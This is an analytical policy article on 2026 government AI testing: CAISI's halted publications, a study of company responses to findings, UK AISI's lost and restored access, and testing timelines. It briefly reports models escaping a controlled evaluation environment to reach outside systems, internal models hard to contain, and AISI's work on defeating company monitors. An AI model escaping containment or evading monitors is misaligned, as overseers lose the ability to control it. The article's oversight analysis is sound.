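Published test results can't always be checked, either. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined more than 100,000 published results and compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator both reported a score for the same model and benchmark. Outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic information needed to reproduce a result, and developers supplied none. CAISI's reports on Chinese models were much more informative, so their loss is more serious for anyone trying to compare methods.

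The government can keep its test questions secret and still disclose the number of tasks, the token budget, the scoring rules and the uncertainty in the results. CAISI did much of this when it kept its PortBench programming tasks private but published the scores. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for private auditors. The developer and an oversight body would receive the full findings, customers would learn how the model performs in their own setting, and others would get anonymous summaries of common failures.

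Confidential access doesn't by itself require the government to withhold its conclusions, since developers have accepted publication in other voluntary assessments. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to private information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without needing their approval, though METR removed some supporting details without marking each omission. The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every three months. It also recommends guarantees that a developer can't block unfavorable findings.

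### Whether companies act on findings

NIST says that CAISI's agreements lead to "voluntary product improvements". If companies fix the problems that testers find, publication may matter less for safety. In a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence of such fixes.

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

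For each significant finding, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 significant findings, or 86%. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of these cases involved binding action.

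The 86% is not the share of findings that companies ignored. Companies may have fixed a flaw quietly, fixed it without crediting the evaluator, or described the change too vaguely to meet the definition. If they had privately dealt with a share $u$ of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be

$$\frac{25+154u}{179}.$$

The share of problems fixed is 14% if companies made no private fixes and 57% if they privately dealt with half of the 154. The study can't establish which figure is closer, but it does show that outsiders can seldom confirm that a company responded. This supports the claim in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders lack reliable ways to check what developers say about safety.

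The headline figures combine government institutes with academics and private evaluators, so they don't give a response rate for AISI or CAISI. Companies may respond more often to an institute that tests a model before release and discusses the results with them. For example, OpenAI worked on the jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6.

The study leaves out most of CAISI's work because the researchers started from published reports. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer vulnerabilities or reported them privately. The halt to published results makes it harder to tell which, and to test NIST's claim about product improvements.

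Casper and his colleagues recommend formal rules for access, company responses, repairs and follow-up, based on the oversight of industries such as food, medicines and transport. Some of these rules would work even when a finding must stay secret. A government could require a company to report privately how it fixed a flaw, retest the model, and publish only the number of serious flaws found and fixed.

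## British access in autumn 2026 and the time available before release

The White House's tighter control of testing soon affected Britain too. AISI relies on American companies for access to the leading closed models, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two of these companies to stop sharing new models with AISI. The interruption was short, but it showed how little say an institute has over when it receives a model and how long it has for testing.

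### From Mythos 5.1 to Gemini 4 Argon

In spring 2026 AISI's access looked secure. A New York Times article in The Indian Express reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release.

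By autumn 2026, the American government had begun to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Its June order barring foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). In August, two sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners who get their models early. The White House called participation voluntary, according to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

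Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model, although comparable American organisations had. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch.

AISI's new director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. The institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear at launch that no organisation outside the United States had the model. De Zoete added that AISI still received some of the most capable models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

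On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

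The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google had started giving Argon to vetted cybersecurity experts around the end of September. It was also taking part in the American government's voluntary process, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*.

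Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the request may have been older. AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's report. Narayan named only Argon, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

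### What officials have confirmed

Britain's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 is well established, because AISI's letter and Anthropic's announcement both state that only American organisations had it. Narayan said that Britain had spent several weeks working with the US government and the companies "to retain access", according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, as a Reuters report in The Indian Express notes.

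The evidence for the White House request is fairly strong but unofficial. Politico cited two anonymous sources, one a senior administration official, and a British official confirmed its report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The evidence for the reversal is mainly the Telegraph's report, though Narayan's announcement a day later is consistent with it.

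Anthropic has not publicly explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1. When it announced the model, it wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access in the US and abroad, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. This suggests that the government had some say in the decision, but doesn't show that the government ordered Anthropic to exclude AISI.

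The senior official told Politico that reviewing models before partners see them had been the policy for "every new frontier model". AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is consistent with that policy if American agencies had finished with Astra early enough. Under such a policy, AISI's time depends on how quickly the American agencies work. If they used the whole 30 days that the June order allows, AISI might not get a model until the first customers did.

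British officials feared that only the US government would review frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). CAISI, the US evaluator, has stopped publishing its results, so if Britain's AISI can't test a model, the public may get no government findings about it.

AISI can test a model like Opus 5.5 through an ordinary customer account after its launch, but by then it is too late to report a flaw before customers start using the model. AISI also needs the developer's help to get a version with reduced safeguards. If a model is restricted to approved American partners, AISI doesn't have even ordinary customer access.

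### The promised British law

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised an AI bill that would focus on large language models and make the institute an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that a minister, Feryal Clark, was still promising legislation in July 2025 when an MP asked about mandatory testing before deployment.

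By April 2026 the emphasis had changed. Asked about compulsory safety assessments, Narayan said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That summer he told Sandle of Reuters that the government would consider regulation if it came to seem useful. In October, the law firm TLT (2026) observed that policymakers still preferred practical tools to AI-specific rules. In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that giving AISI the power to compel access would still require new legislation.

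A British law requiring developers to share models might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. If it applied only to models on sale in Britain, it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered solely to American organisations. A broader law could leave a company facing a British order to share a model and an American request not to. Legal powers would help most when a developer is reluctant to share a model but its own government doesn't object.

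They would also call for closer supervision of the institute. On 7 September Byrne (2026), chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that a request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. When Narayan discussed the restored access in October, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" while it relied on other countries' technology.

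### Do results arrive before release?

The table compares release dates in 2026 with the first public government result, whether the institute or the developer published it.

| Model | Release | First public government result | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, to selected companies | 13 April, six days later | Hacking |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | Same day, in OpenAI's system card | Hacking ability and safeguards |
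| GLM-5.2 | June | Mid-July | Hacking, agent hijacking, refusals on hacking and biology |
| GPT-5.6 | July | At launch, in OpenAI's documents | Safeguards against hacking |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July, with weights due by 27 July | 23 July, seven days later | Hacking |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to approved American partners | None by late November | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | By mid-September | 28 September | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations |
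| Gemini 4 Argon | About 30 September, to vetted defenders | None by late November, though AISI was testing it by 12 October | Not disclosed |

(The release month for GLM-5.2 is an inference from the institutes' comparisons with older models. The dates for GPT-5.5 and Argon come from the system card and from press coverage.)

AISI tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, so OpenAI could receive its findings in time to make changes. The earliest public result in the table came from the developer on launch day. AISI published its own account of GPT-5.5 about a week after the model's launch.

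Kimi K3 is a partial exception. When the institutes published, people could already use it through Moonshot AI's service, but nobody outside the company could yet download the weights. A government that learned of a serious danger on 23 July would have had four days to persuade Moonshot to withhold them. A warning about GLM-5.2 could only have helped defenders prepare.

The six days for Mythos Preview may also make AISI look faster than it was. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) describes the results for the stronger checkpoint, which AISI published on 13 May. If Epoch AI is right that Anthropic's partners had been using that checkpoint since 7 April, the public waited 36 days for figures on the model those partners were using.

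Governments often test models for hacking before release, and results follow within days or weeks. They have published much less on other risks. What they have published includes CAISI's biology refusal tests of GLM-5.2 and AISI's sabotage results for Mythos Preview, which came 20 days after the announcement. No government has published a laboratory study of how much any of these eight models helps a novice. AISI also shares findings privately with companies and agencies, so some pre-release biology or chemistry tests may have taken place without a public record.

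### Where the time goes

Evaluators need access to a model before they can test it, and no software can speed that up. UK AISI waited on American policy for access to Mythos 5.1, and the way Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3 limited the tests the institutes could run. Agreements signed in advance can help with ordinary delays. According to its blog, AISI extended its arrangement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

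Staff and money limit how many models an institute can test at once. CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

AISI has more money but still has trouble hiring. In May, The New York Times put its staff at roughly 100 and its government backing at £360 million in total, not per year. Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000, and some turned down offers worth millions of dollars from AI companies. Even if 100 people all earned that maximum, their salaries would come to $19.5 million, less than a quarter of the institute's annual budget. The main obstacle to hiring may therefore be public pay rules more than the size of the budget. Another obstacle is slow security clearance, which can keep experts who have not lived in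 Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

New tasks take months to build. AISI needed five months for Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, and spent two years on the software that runs its evaluations. It released parts of that software in June 2026, so other institutes can now save some of the work. AI coding tools can probably speed up the programming, but experts must still check that a task is solvable and tests what they intended. Mistakes can have serious consequences. A faulty prompt contributed to the July incident, after which AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and put several teams to work on security.

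Running long tasks is easier to speed up. If an institute needs $n$ runs of $t$ hours each and can carry out $m$ at once, the total time is

$$T=\left\lceil \frac{n}{m}\right\rceil t .$$

GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. Eleven runs of that length would take nearly 20 days in sequence, or under two days in parallel. Adding machines can't reduce the total time below the length of a single run.

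Software can also avoid unnecessary runs. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise or stable. To estimate a success rate $p$ with a standard error of $e$, evaluators need about

$$n=\frac{p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

independent runs. For a standard error of 10 percentage points, that means 25 runs if the model succeeds half the time, but only five if it succeeds 95% of the time. Evaluators don't know $p$ at the start, so a tool of this kind has to update its estimate as results come in. Stopping early also gives them fewer chances to see rare behaviour.

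Automation only partly helps with checking transcripts. If each run took an hour to review, one person would need about three working weeks to review the 122 runs in AISI's July comparison of cyber ranges. If software flagged 15% of the runs and the reviewer read only those, the reading would take about 18 hours, but the reviewer would miss any cheating in the other runs. Reviewers can limit this problem by also reading a random sample of the unflagged runs.

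### Tests that take longer to build than they last

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026), METR described a problem that faster testing would not solve. It found that public models could complete, with a 50% success rate, some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

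At that rate, the horizon grows during the five months it takes to build a range like Zero Energy by a factor of

$$2^{5/3.6}\approx 2.6 .$$

A test designed around 27-hour tasks would thus be ready when models could complete 71-hour tasks. This projection assumes that the trend for METR's largely software-based tasks also applies to network attacks, which may not be true. To compare models with humans on a 71-hour task, an institute would have to pay an expert for about nine working days, and it would need several experts to learn how much their times vary.

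Scoring also gets harder, because experts have to spend time judging open-ended research projects. Once models outperform the available experts, comparing them with those experts no longer shows how far ahead the models are. METR found that models were also improving at hard-to-score work, so institutes would lose coverage if they tested only tasks with checkable answers.

### Models in use before release

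An institute that finished every test by launch day might still be too late, because companies use models internally before releasing them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists three dangers during this internal use: staff could misuse a model, outsiders could steal it, or the model could act harmfully on its own.

The last of these has already happened during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped a controlled environment and reached outside systems. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, describes the changes the company had made since. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outside customers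 receive it. OpenAI's own bodies still make the final decisions, and a government test before release would come after most of this process.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the report, staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a company did so, a test tied to release would never take place, but the company could still use the model to write code and do research. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

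AISI has made a similar shift. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on the day of Narayan's announcement, argues that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing them. AISI wants to help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but says it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

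Release still matters for misuse. Criminals can't use a model before the company offers it to customers, unless someone steals it, and evaluators can't test the final safeguards until those exist. Release also has a public date, whereas outsiders seldom know when staff begin to use a new model. An institute that waits for release can examine misuse risks properly, but it will be late for theft and loss of control, which should be checked earlier, ideally before a model gets access to company systems.

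### Ways to give testers more time

Continuous testing would cover new checkpoints and later updates as well as major launches. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art, which saves effort but can miss an update that makes an existing product more dangerous. If an institute tested the newest model from each of five developers every month, it would run 60 rounds of tests a year. AISI estimated in 2024 that automated tests with quality checks and a report take one to two weeks, so 60 rounds would take 60 to 120 team-weeks, which one to three teams could handle. That seems feasible for AISI but would take up much of CAISI's capacity, and the schedule excludes slower work such as laboratory trials.

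Private firms could do some of the testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for British assurance companies, which the national accreditation service could then certify. This would widen AISI's remit and take up the time of its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. Certified firms would still need developers' permission to test closed models, so they would add staff but not solve the access problem.

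Testing during training would give the earliest warning, and it has a precedent. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. However, evaluators would have to repeat many tests on the finished model, and developers would have to share more secrets. The New York Times reported in May that AISI's researchers did not receive information about how the leading models were trained. An institute can learn something about internal use with less access by testing the company's precautions. For example, in July 2026 AISI published early lessons from trying to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

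Fixed waiting periods would give testers a known amount of time. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which he described as an experiment. Two weeks is enough for automated tests and some attacks on safeguards, but not for an eight-week laboratory trial. Any fixed period would also be too long for some models, such as modest updates, and too short for some dangerous ones, which a company could release before testers had finished. Requiring each model to wait until evaluators have completed a specified set of tests would avoid this, but a slow or understaffed institute could then hold up a launch.

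Several companies have already slowed their releases. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its next launch, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). By November, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra and acknowledged that its own safety requirements were slowing releases. Amodei said Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Testers with enough staff could still use the six weeks to build harder tasks or examine existing models.

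Slower releases cost companies revenue and may lose them customers to competitors that don't wait. Hospitals and small firms outside the trusted-partner programmes would also wait longer for a tool to find flaws in their software. If development continues at the same speed inside the company, the gap between its public and internal models grows, leaving more of the frontier examined only by the company's staff. Delaying release gives governments more time to test for misuse, but it helps with the risks of internal use only if governments get access during the delay.
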